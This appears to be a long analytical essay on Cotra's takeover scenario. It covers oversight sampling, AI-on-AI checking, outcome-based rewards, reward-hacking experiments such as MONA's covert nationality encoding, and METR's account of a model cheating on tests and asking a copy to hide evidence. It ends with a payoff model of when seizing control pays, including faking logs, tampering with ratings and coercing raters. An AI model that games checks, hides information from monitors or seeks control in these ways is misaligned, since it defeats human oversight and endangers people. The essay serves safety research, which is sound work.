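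People who can't read everything can still read a sample. Suppose reviewers look at a randomly chosen share s of the copies' actions and recognise a bad one with probability d when they see it. They catch any particular bad action with probability s × d, and at least one of n independent bad actions with probability

1 − (1 − s·d)^n

If a company reviews 1% of actions and its reviewers spot half of the bad ones they see, each bad action has a 0.5% chance of being caught. The chance that reviewers catch at least one is about 50% if the copies commit 139 bad actions, and about 99% if they commit 1,000.

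Sampling of this kind is good at finding habits. If Alex often exaggerated its results, Magma would soon know. But if one copy quietly changed the code that controls access to Magma's servers, and did so only once, there would be a 1 in 200 chance of anyone seeing it. This matters for Cotra's scenario because a model playing the training game has no reason to misbehave often.

The calculation makes two assumptions that favor the reviewers. It treats their misses as independent, but if every reviewer overlooks the same kind of flaw, d is zero for that flaw and a thousand instances are no easier to catch than one. It also assumes that Alex can't predict which actions people will look at. If it can, it will behave well in those actions.

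Instead of sampling at random, Magma could require a person to approve every action of certain dangerous kinds, such as changes to security settings, large payments and orders for synthetic DNA. For those actions s is 100%, and the chance of catching a single bad one rises from 0.5% to 50%. This is a big improvement and adds little work, provided that the dangerous actions are few and somebody can list them in advance. It would not help much against a plan made up of many steps that each look harmless.

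### Reviews that come too late

A company with enough reviewers to read everything might still read it too late. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as depending on a loop in which people sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. The loop can fail even when every part works, because the information lags behind events or leaves too little time to react.

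Cotra estimates that a copy might think a hundred times faster than a person. At that speed, between a reviewer going home at five and coming back at nine, a copy would do 1,600 hours of work by human standards, or 200 eight-hour days. The figure would be lower if the copy had to wait for experiments. Even so, by the time the reviewer finds a mistake, other copies may have built on it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw in a trained model is especially expensive to fix, because the model has to be trained again, and that people may not be able to detect it at all.

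Magma could avoid this by making the copies wait for approval. Suppose a copy takes one hour to write a change and a person takes eight hours to review it. If the copy can do nothing else until the change is approved, it is idle for eight hours out of nine. If it works on other things in the meantime, unreviewed work piles up, and the problem becomes volume instead of speed. Speed therefore prevents review only if the company decides that the delay is unacceptable, which would happen often under Cotra's assumption that companies race forward.

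### Work that is hard to judge

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked at what it takes to judge AI research properly. They chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, and gave the central question of each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and separate computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, and rejected both.

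The agents did all the engineering without help but failed at research judgement. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave them up too early and drew broad conclusions from the negative results. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders, who had their own answers to the same questions, knew that an AI had written the papers.

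The graders were confident in their verdicts, and the agents' papers were simply poor, so the study is not evidence that people can no longer judge AI research. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant attempts to disguise results, and the agents mostly dropped their more flattering claims when experiments failed to support them. The study is better evidence of how much time checking takes. The graders had themselves spent months on the questions, and this kind of grading takes days, which is why the study covered only two papers. No company could check the work of tens of thousands of agents this way.

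Human judgement is much less reliable when less effort goes into it. NeurIPS has twice run an experiment in which two separate committees reviewed the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. Humans wrote most of those papers, and nobody had trained these writers by rewarding them for whatever got past reviewers.

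### Where checking stays cheap

Some work is far easier to check than to produce. In a machine-checked proof, the author writes every step of a mathematical argument in a formal language, and a small program tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. If the program is sound, people can rely on a proof that passes, even if it runs to a million lines and its author is a system that nobody trusts. They still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, but this is usually a much smaller job than following the proof, so the volume, speed and difficulty of the work matter less.

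Cotra agrees that requiring Alex to justify its claims would probably work well in mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations are unusually easy and decisive. Much engineering work is also easy to check. For example, anyone can time a program or measure a model's accuracy on questions it has not seen. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of AI development is open-ended research and how much is improving a score that a computer can calculate. If most of it is the second kind, Magma could check a large part of Alex's work automatically.

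A test shows only whether a system has the property being tested. A chip can meet its speed target and still contain a backdoor. A formal proof that a program sorts a list correctly does not show whether the program also sends a copy of the list to someone else.

In *Appendices*, Cotra names policy, economics, sociology and parts of biology as fields that lack a decisive check. Rigorous studies in these fields can be too expensive to run, and readers with different prior beliefs often draw different conclusions from them. People may also be wrong about what counts as good evidence. In Cotra's medieval Church example, Alex's most successful justifications would have rested on scripture and papal declarations. The list could also include the parts of AI research where Kirgis's agents did badly, such as deciding what evidence would settle a question and recognising a dead end. Magma also has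 no easy test for what it most needs to know, which is whether a given action is honest and harmless.

### AI systems as checkers

The main reply to these problems is that AI systems can check other AI systems. An AI reviewer doesn't tire and can read code as fast as another copy writes it. In the sampling calculation, it can raise s from 1% to 100%. If it too spots half of the bad actions it reads, the chance of catching any given one rises from 0.5% to 50%. AI checking could therefore do much to solve the problems of volume and speed. It would help with difficulty only if the checker can recognise the failures that matter and will report them.

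Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games between a "Guard" and a "Houdini", a model that tries to get past it. They gave the models separate ratings for the two roles, using the Elo system from chess. If G is the Guard's rating and H is Houdini's, the Guard wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal, 24% when it is 200 points behind, 9% when it is 400 behind, and 1% when it is 800 behind.

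These are ratings for skill at a particular game, and general ability feeds into them differently from game to game. Engels and colleagues therefore fitted a curve for each game and asked how oversight would fare if the target system were 400 points ahead of the first trusted overseer in general ability. They allowed for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The estimated chances of success were:

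- *Debate*, in which a judge decides a question after reading two models argue opposite sides: 51.7%.
- *Mafia*, a party game in which five villagers try to identify a hidden killer: 13.5%.
- *Backdoor Code*, in which a model hides a fault in a program that still passes its original tests: 10.0%.
- *Wargames*, in which an AI tries to escape from a fictional company: 9.4%.

Oversight was even less likely to succeed when the systems being overseen were stronger. Nesting oversight does not solve this, because every step has to succeed. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, the whole chain works only 59% of the time.

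Stronger models did better at Backdoor Code largely because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better. In Debate, more able debaters were no better at defeating the judge, but more able judges did improve. Engels and colleagues consider that promising because it suggests that a good judge might still judge well when the debaters are very persuasive. But their version of debate assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other, and advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. Because the backdoors were often obvious to people and the escapes were only role-played, the percentages are not reliable forecasts for real companies. The differences between the games are more informative.

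Kirgis and colleagues also had AI reviewers look at their agents' papers. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the human graders' objections. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper. An outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

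In 2022, Cotra considered whether models almost as capable as Alex could supervise it. She wrote that turning this idea into a workable strategy was far from straightforward. She also thought there might be little time to do it, because the helpers would have to be very capable themselves and models might soon become too capable to control easily.

*Appendices* adds more specific objections to debate and to *amplification*, methods that try to break a hard question into parts so simple that any evaluator would get them right. As far as she knew, nobody had shown how to do this for a question like whether an action is harmless. The only systematic study of debate she knew of, which used people in place of models, had concluded that dishonest debaters often have a way to win. Even a method that worked might need more computation or data than ordinary human feedback, so competing companies would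 be tempted to cut corners. Later results on debate somewhat soften the objection about dishonest debaters, but they don't show how to break down a question like whether an action is harmless, because the judges were answering benchmark questions with known answers.

She still saw a possible role for AI checkers. Her list of measures that might help more than the basic ones includes setting several different kinds of models against each other. Some would predict early signs of a takeover, such as what security cameras in data centres will show, and others would earn reward for exposing takeover plans. Using different models matters because copies of one model have so much in common, but companies don't always do it. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, roon, who says that staff have no real choice but to ask another copy of Astra, the company's leading model, to read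 what the first one wrote. Bodkin and colleagues know of no frontier company that has documented using methods like debate in production.

A company could at least measure how good its checkers are. Bodkin and colleagues describe a test, proposed by Chan and colleagues, in which testers instruct an AI system to sabotage research and see whether the company's usual oversight catches the sabotage. The company would then have a measured value of d instead of a guess, but only for the kinds of sabotage the testers thought to request.

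### Measuring how much people still check

Cotra has suggested tracking the share of a company's pull requests that AI mostly wrote and AI mostly reviewed, as a measure of how far people have stopped checking the work (interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan…*, 2026, recorded in October 2025). A rising share would indicate that the models were more capable and that the company was deferring to them more. It would also give some warning of very rapid progress, because having people review and approve the work limits how fast progress can be.

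Figures from He and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the indicator at one company. By the end of their study, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and 32% of all pull requests had no human review, so between 22% and 32% were both written by AI and not reviewed by a human. If an approval without comment doesn't count as review, 79% had no human review, and the range rises to between 69% and 79%. Some of these changes may have had no AI review either. The indicator is useful, but a company could more than double it or cut it by more than half by changing its definition of a review.

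It also measures who approved a change, not whether they understood it. Bodkin and colleagues observe that Anthropic's definition of work that Claude "leads" has the same gap, since the person supervising need not understand the output. They propose that independent auditors choose important pieces of research and ask the staff responsible to explain them without AI help. If the staff couldn't, work on that piece would stop until they could. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make people read more carefully. Because the auditors would look at only a sample, they would probably find a team that had generally stopped understanding its own work but miss a single change that nobody understood.

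## How rewards shift from judging actions to judging outcomes

Magma continues to train Alex after deployment, so it has to keep scoring the copies' work. In the lab, evaluators could consider both what Alex did and what came of it. Once they can no longer tell how many widgets the Tulsa factory should make, any score for that decision alone would be a guess. Asking Alex for its reasons doesn't help if they can't follow them. But they can still see whether the factory made money, so they leave the decision to Alex and reward the profit.

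In a footnote, Cotra lists the signals that Magma could train on in this phase:

- more human feedback and automated scores, as in the lab
- how efficiently the chips that the copies design can compute
- how well the new models that they train perform
- whether experiments bear out their scientific hypotheses
- how much money they make for Magma each day

Most of these are still quite specific, such as a chip's efficiency, which engineers can test on a bench. Cotra expects people to rely on much broader signs, such as rising profits, as they lose track of the work. Alex would also learn the least from the broadest signs, because it is almost impossible to tell from a company's daily profit which of several hundred thousand copies earned it. Rewards this crude might change Alex's habits only slowly, and its behaviour would then depend mostly on what it had learned in the lab.

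Magma was already using some results as rewards in the lab, such as game scores, so the change after deployment is one of degree. To put it formally, let A(s, a) be an *action-based reward*, the score that a person or an automated checker gives after inspecting action a in situation s. Let B(m) be an *outcome-based reward*, a score that depends only on m, the recorded measurement of some result. If w is the weight on inspection, the total is

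reward = w·A(s, a) + (1 − w)·B(m)

As people become able to judge fewer of the copies' actions, w falls.

An outcome-based reward depends on the recorded result, which can differ from the real one. If y is the true result and e is the error in the record, then

m = y + e

Training on B(m) favours anything that raises m, whether by improving y or by inflating e. Even an accurate record leaves out whatever Magma chose not to measure.

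### The same saving reported in three ways

Cotra gives the example of a model that makes Magma's supply chain more efficient from day to day, which people notice, and less able to withstand rare but very costly shortages, which they tend to overlook. Suppose that an agent manages a factory's supplies and that its yearly reward is the saving it reports, in millions of dollars. It could report $4 million by any of these methods:

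- *Honest work.* The agent combines half-empty deliveries and really does save $4 million.
- *Cutting a safety margin.* It stops keeping spare parts that cost $4 million a year to store. The parts protected the factory against a shortage that has a 5% chance of happening each year and would cost $200 million.
- *Altering the record.* It moves $4 million of freight bills to another department's account and saves nothing.

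| Method | Reported saving | Average true effect per year | Reward in a year without a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | $4 million | $4 million gain | 4 |
| Cutting a safety margin | $4 million | $6 million loss | 4 |
| Altering the record | $4 million | None | 4 |

The $6 million loss comes from saving $4 million on storage but losing an average of $10 million more a year to shortages. An inspector who read the order to run down the stock could ask what the stock was for, and one who opened the accounts could find the freight bills in the wrong place. Action-based reward can therefore distinguish the three methods if the inspector looks at the right action and understands it.

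Outcome-based reward could also discourage the agent from cutting the stock if the company waited long enough. Subtracting the full cost of a shortage from the agent's reward would make its average reward for cutting the stock minus 6, the same as the true effect. But there is a 77% chance that five years will pass without a shortage, and by then the agent will have reported savings of $20 million. The company could learn sooner by trying the policy at many factories, unless a single shortage would hit them all at once. It can't wait twenty years for evidence if the copies are changing the business every month.

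Cotra thinks people often make this kind of mistake. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many investors underestimated the risk of a housing crash. People are also slow to deal with harms that affect many people a little, such as air pollution. If the people who choose the measure underestimate such a harm, they will probably leave it out, and the agent will not be penalized for causing it.

Altering the record is a different problem, because an audit can reveal it immediately. Suppose an audit catches the alteration with probability q and the company then imposes a penalty F. Altering the record still has a positive expected reward if

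(1 − q)·4 > q·F

With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty has to be at least 36, nine times the gain, to remove the incentive. With a 1% chance, it has to be at least 396. Companies can set any penalty they like in training, but the agent learns to avoid only what the company might find. In *Appendices*, Cotra argues that if Magma later corrects the rewards for bad behaviour it discovers, Alex will learn to maximise the final recorded reward, after all corrections. Alex would then avoid alterations that people might eventually uncover, but would still have reason to make those they would not.

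### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues described an early experiment comparing the two kinds of feedback on school mathematics. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model on problems with whole-number answers. These problems are now too easy to challenge leading models, but they allow a clean comparison because people can check both the answer and every step.

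One version learned to imitate full solutions written by people, which Uesato and colleagues count as feedback on the process. Another saw only five worked examples. It then generated 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on those that reached the right answer, whatever the reasoning. They measured how often each version got the answer wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step:

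| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarding right answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |

The second version's answers were almost as good as the first's, and it needed far less human work. People wrote only one to four tokens of answer per problem, compared with hundreds for a full solution. But when its answer was right, its reasoning was faulty nearly twice as often as the first version's. One solution gave the correct number of face masks used over two days after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

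The gap in reasoning is less certain than it looks from the averages, because the annotators, who checked 200 solutions per model, often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The rate was 4.8% for the first version and 7.9% for the second when both annotators had to find a mistake, but 18.0% and 31.7% when only one had to.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a *reward model*, a separate model that scores solutions, using only whether final answers were right. Its scores for individual steps agreed with human judgements 85% of the time, but with its training labels only 77% of the time. Recognising sound steps was apparently easier for the model than working out the answer. When the researchers used a reward model of this kind to select solutions for training, 5.5% of right answers rested on faulty reasoning, compared with 12.4% when they selected by the answer alone. Feedback on outcomes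 can therefore teach good reasoning if good reasoning is the main way to get a good outcome.

Uesato and colleagues expect this to hold more often in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step usually spoils the answer. By contrast, manipulating customers may increase the satisfaction they report. The researchers advise rewarding outcomes when a reliable and complete measure exists, and rewarding the process otherwise. By that standard, a proof checker might justify rewarding outcomes for formal proofs. Company profit is a poor measure of whether people are better off, because it leaves out most of what affects them.

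### Approving one step at a time

Unlike the mathematics models, the agents in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) could change how people marked their work. The experiments tested for *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward by behaving in a way that the designers would not want if they understood it. *MONA* focuses mainly on hacks that need several steps, because an early step can weaken the check on a later one.

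MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning counts later rewards as well as the immediate one, so a large reward later on can reinforce an action that made it possible. MONA sets the discount factor γ to zero, which leaves only the immediate reward r(t), and adds the overseer's own forecast v(t) of how useful the action will be:

r(t) + v(t)

The overseer must make this forecast without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

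In the first experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests and for code that passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, such as a set that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high measured reward but did badly on better, held-back tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on the held-back tests. Both agents were scored the same way at each step, and the only difference was that ordinary training let the reward for the code reinforce the choice of easy tests. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the model already wrote code well and the researchers had to tell it that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

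In the second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that an agent going by cash flow would be right 70% of the time, while one that knew the nationality could always be right.

Ordinary training produced an agent that hardly ever triggered the monitor but scored higher than it could have without knowing applicants' nationality. It hid the nationality in the tone of its rewritten applications. It described one Welsh applicant, whom the data marked for approval, as having a very low ratio of debt to income, though her expenses almost equaled her income. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the agent warned that she had very little money left over. Swapping nationalities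 across the applications greatly reduced this agent's performance but didn't change the MONA agent's. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent could without using nationality.

In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the agent still hid the information. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding results can teach an agent to pass itself hidden information, but it is weak evidence that the penalty caused the hiding.

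A third experiment used a grid world where an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in, collecting the reward twice, while the MONA agent pushed in only one.

MONA stopped working when the researchers let outcomes influence the overseer's approval again. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's forecast with the actual score that a fixed copy of the model obtained from the rewritten application. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to this copy through its tone. This result is awkward for Magma because evaluators who can't judge a decision itself would want to check how it turned out.

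MONA also cannot give evaluators knowledge they lack. If nobody can forecast how useful a production target for Tulsa will be, the approval is a guess too. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could get better forecasts by paying a research team or setting up a prediction market. But traders might spot the coded nationality and correctly predict a high score without ever mentioning that the agent was cheating.

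MONA also reduces performance whenever the overseer can't understand a good plan. The standard example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, that leading players first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, and they don't recommend the method for today's systems. If Magma is racing other companies, as Cotra assumes, it will have a strong reason to reward outcomes instead.

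### How METR scored a model that cheated

By 2026 the problem had also affected the measurement of AI abilities. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. When METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed details of the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

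The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. Under that rule, Sol's time horizon was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Counting cheating as success made the horizon at least 24 times longer, far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

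A company that rewarded only passed tests would in effect be choosing the last row of the table. METR could correct the score because it looked at how Sol got its results, and the correction is only as good as METR's ability to detect cheating. The evaluation does not show why Sol cheated, because METR was testing Sol, not training it. METR also believes the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat.

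METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It credited OpenAI with extensively monitoring internal use of the model and with not penalising the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Such penalties could have taught it to conceal its intentions. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This is close to Cotra's argument about penalties, though METR is describing a possibility it did not observe in Sol.

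METR's judgement is not fully independent, because OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result.

### Whether results are harder to fake than approval

Much of Cotra's worry about the lab is that evaluators reward flattery and convincing falsehoods. Judging outcomes could help, because results should be harder to influence than evaluators. A badly designed chip won't run faster because Alex wrote a persuasive report about it. Farquhar and colleagues cite a proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce flattery by showing raters the simulated results of an AI system's advice before they score it. But Farquhar's group still prefers to judge actions by foresight, because feedback on results can reward hacks that unfold over several steps.

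Cotra argues that people learn about most results through records and other people, and that Alex could come to control both. If Magma's staff asked for the copies' logs, bug reports or running programs, Alex could give them impressive fakes. She thinks this is more plausible if Alex has written almost all of the data centre's code and designed almost all of its hardware. With enough power, Alex could also coerce the people who enter the scores, as part of a wider attempt to seize control.

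*Appendices* describes smaller versions of this that might be possible even in the lab. Alex might edit the log of its past predictions once it knew what had happened. It might show raters a fake attention check that told them to click "thumbs up", or change the rating software so that "thumbs down" counted as approval. It might offer a Magma employee ideas good enough to win a promotion if the employee gave it a better score. Cotra considers these acts more speculative than flattery, because opportunities may be rare and people would punish the acts severely if they discovered them. But if Alex tried one even once and got away with it for a while, the reward would immediately strengthen whatever had led it to try.

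Some evidence suggests that agents will alter records to meet a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an agent can improve a performance figure by breaking a legal, ethical or safety rule. In one example, a script admits patients whose laboratory result is no higher than 10, and the agent decides it needs to "correct" the patients' records, supposedly to fix data quality problems. When later asked to evaluate their own behaviour, the models often judged it unethical. The targets were in the agents' instructions, so the scenarios test how agents behave under such pressure, not what outcome-based training teaches them.

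Cotra's answer is strongest when the copies produce the only evidence, as they might in a data centre that they built and run. It is weaker when somebody outside the company can measure the result, as when a customer tests a chip or a bank confirms an account balance. Magma could therefore make e much harder to inflate by relying on outside measurements for as long as they remained independent of Alex.

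But even a perfectly accurate record would not show how Alex got the result. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent, rewarded for profit, that discovers it can make money by sending ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. The money is real, so an outside bank would confirm it. A basic scanner might catch the malicious code, but if the company trained the agent against that scanner, the agent might learn to compress the code to evade detection. They compare this to treating bacteria with a weak antibiotic, which selects for the resistant ones.

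A person who came across the ransomware could penalise it even if nobody had written a rule against it, whereas an automatic profit score would count the money as a success. This fits Cotra's view that human feedback, though dangerous, is better than fully automated reward. *Appendices* suggests some measures that might help more than the basic ones, including training evaluators to resist manipulation and telling them to base rewards mainly or entirely on whether the model followed honest procedures rather than on its results. This would raise w again, but only for work whose procedures the evaluators could still understand.

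## When seizing control pays more than complying

People can't give Alex the maximum reward all the time, however carefully they score its work. Training improves Alex only if good results get more reward than mediocre ones, and evaluators sometimes mark good work down by mistake. If Alex permanently controlled its own rewards, it could set them to the maximum. Cotra infers that once the copies are powerful enough, trying to seize control would have a higher expected reward than doing what people want, even in the loose sense of playing the training game. Loss of control here means that people can no longer correct or stop the copies.

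The argument does not require Alex to have feelings. Karnofsky's *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (2022) uses "aim" for a system that uses calculation and planning to reach a particular state of the world, as the chess computer Deep Blue aimed for checkmate. In that sense, a payoff is just the score the system uses to rank outcomes.

### The takeover threshold

Let T be the model's payoff if it seizes control, F its payoff if it tries and fails, and C its payoff if it complies. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected payoff is p·T + (1 − p)·F, which is greater than C when

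p > (C − F) ÷ (T − F)

The right-hand side is the *takeover threshold*. Suppose that T is 1 and C is 0.8, so that compliance earns 80% of what control would bring. If a failed attempt earns 0, the threshold is 0.80. If Magma punishes failure with a payoff of −3, the threshold is 3.8 ÷ 4, or 0.95. Other values of C and F give these thresholds:

| Payoff for compliance | F = 0 | F = −3 | F = −9 |
|---|---|---|---|
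| 0.80 | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 98.75% | 99.5% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 99.75% | 99.9% |
| 1.00 | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

A punishment of −3 raises the threshold by 15 percentage points, but tripling it adds only 3 more. No finite punishment brings the threshold to 100%, so if p keeps rising, a harsher punishment only delays the attempt. Raising C from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the threshold as much as the punishment of −3 does, and if C reaches T, even certain success is no better than compliance. Magma can narrow the gap between C and T, but on Cotra's account it can't close the gap while it still uses reward to improve Alex.

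Magma has less influence over T. Someone who controls the reward records might be able to enter numbers that no evaluator would give. If Alex could give itself 100, and valued that a hundred times as much as 1, the threshold with C at 0.8 and F at −3 would fall from 95% to under 4%. No one knows whether a trained model would value numbers far outside its experience in this way.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar comparison in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). He argues that a model makes this comparison only if it can plan, its plans govern its behaviour, it sticks to them, and it considers a takeover as one of its options. People with everyday goals, such as fetching coffee, usually don't consider that option. He then names five factors in the decision, four of which correspond to T, F, C and p. The fifth is the model's *inhibitions*, its aversion to things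 it would have to do to take over, such as lying or killing.

Carlsmith thinks that the classic arguments for AI takeover rely on a probability of success, p, so close to 1 that the other factors hardly matter. In his example, an AI that wants to make a single paperclip takes over the world to check again and again that the paperclip exists. This makes sense only if takeover has almost no downside. Even a 1% risk that people would shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip would make the plan much less attractive, because the value of complying, C, is already almost equal to the value of takeover, T. In Cotra's scenario, p rises over time, so it must pass through a range in which these tradeoffs matter.

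### How deployment raises the chance of success

In the lab, p is close to zero because Alex can reach only Magma's servers, and engineers can revert it to an older version. After deployment, copies of Alex send out software, designs for chips and robots, orders for synthetic DNA, payments and emails. Cotra adds that Magma might let them hire people, make investments or operate machinery remotely where the work requires it. The copies also grow in number and ability while the people watching them understand less. All of these changes increase p.

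A model could therefore follow one rule throughout, complying below the threshold and attempting a takeover above it. With a threshold of 95%, it would behave perfectly both in the lab, where p is 1%, and after deployment, when p is 90%. At 96% it would try to take over, even though its dispositions had not changed since the lab, where tests showed only how it behaved while it was weak.

Cotra regards an attempt to seize control as a case of a model generalising well, because it applies the skill it learned in training to a new situation. Many ordinary safety problems, such as offensive speech, tend to improve as models generalise better, but she expects this one to get worse.

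Magma could stage an opportunity to take over and watch what Alex does. Cotra thinks it would be hard to make the opportunity convincing, because a model could hold back until it saw something that would take too many resources to fake. She credits Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, with the example of factoring an extremely large number. Nobody would use that much computation for a training exercise, but somebody would probably factor such a number eventually.

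### What Alex would gain

"Maximising reward" is ambiguous after deployment, and Cotra considers three readings. Alex might be pursuing:

- *The recorded number.* It would then have reason to seize the data centre that holds the record, edit the data, and defend the building against people who want to take it back and enter a very negative reward.
- *The act of giving a high score.* It could take the people who enter scores hostage, force them to enter high ones, and fight off any rescue.
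- *People's belief that it is doing well.* It could control everything they see of its work, or work on their minds directly through drugs, indoctrination or brain surgery.

It is not obvious that any of these aims requires a full takeover, because seizing one data centre is a much smaller task than overthrowing humanity. Cotra's answer is that Alex would also have to defend what it seized. Suppose Alex has a 99% chance each day of holding the building. It then has a 74% chance of holding it for thirty days, but less than a 3% chance of holding it for a year. An aim that requires permanent control therefore gives Alex a reason to remove people's ability to retake the building, whereas one that ends within the month might not.

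She also finds it very plausible that Alex would not aim at reward at all. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but they ended up wanting companionship, money and prestige. Alex might likewise develop a mixture of aims that grew out of its training but are very different from reward. For Magma, controlling Alex would then be like trying to rule a technologically advanced alien species, deciding which of its members continue to exist and altering their psychology to suit human interests. Whatever the aliens wanted, they would probably get more of it if Magma did not have this power.

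The main exception is a model that sincerely wants to help and empower people. T could be lower than C for such a model, in which case it would never attempt a takeover. Cotra accepts that this is possible, and that an aim like helping people is more likely to develop than a random one like making paperclips, because a drive to help would have earned reward early in training. But so would drives to understand the world, to finish tasks quickly, or to do things too strange for people to describe. By the end of training, all of these drives would produce the same behaviour, so Magma would have no reason to think its model had the benevolent one.

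Cotra concludes from this that benevolence would be a lucky accident. The number of possible aims isn't enough to support that conclusion. Carlsmith cites Ben Garfinkel's reply to this kind of argument, that most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, yet working cars exist. The outcome depends on how strongly training selects among the possible aims, which Carlsmith regards as an open empirical question. Cotra's better argument is that Magma selects by behaviour alone, and the aims that matter all produce the same behaviour. This argument is weaker if the model's aims form before it understands its situation well enough to play the training game.

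Cotra thinks that Alex would need something more like Stockholm syndrome, the attachment some hostages form to their captors, to leave people fully in charge when it would benefit from control. Moral rules might restrain it, since few people are psychopaths and many ambitious people refuse to steal or kill. She replies that the copies of Alex would be living under the nearly absolute control of a group that doesn't share their values, and that humans in that position would not need to be psychopaths to rebel. Alex might still try to limit the harm it did during a takeover.

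Under the formula, inhibitions could do more than this reply allows. Carlsmith treats an inhibition against the steps needed for success as making success worth less to the model, so it reduces T. With C at 0.8 and F at 0, an inhibition worth 0.1 raises the threshold from 80% to 89%, and one worth 0.2 removes the incentive entirely. A very powerful AI might find a route that avoided whatever its rules forbade, but a weaker one might have only a few routes, such as lying to its operators or hacking data centres. Carlsmith thinks that fairly crude training against lying and hacking could then be enough. However, if Magma trains Alex only on the lies it catches, Alex might acquire an inhibition against getting caught rather than against lying.

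Offering AI systems more in return could also make compliance more attractive. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argued that even an AI with alien values could do better by selling its labour and buying what it wants than by fighting a costly and risky war. He added that as an AI grows more powerful, takeover becomes easier but may offer less extra benefit, because compromise would also give the AI more. Another commenter expected AI systems to value the peaceful option at close to zero, because their aims would barely overlap with ours. In Cotra's scenario, the copies cannot make such a bargain because Magma owns them, keeps what they earn and can rewrite their aims.

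### Why punishment may select for patience

Alex might misjudge its chances and try to seize control too early. Cotra expects that if Magma caught it bypassing security, the company would penalise the act and train it away. She expects this to greatly reduce the misbehaviour that Magma can detect, leaving the company with fewer warnings. But penalties discourage only what people could punish later, and nobody could punish a swift and complete coup. She thinks Alex would become more patient and calculating. Karnofsky makes the same point about small deceptions, arguing that developers implicitly reward whatever they fail to notice.

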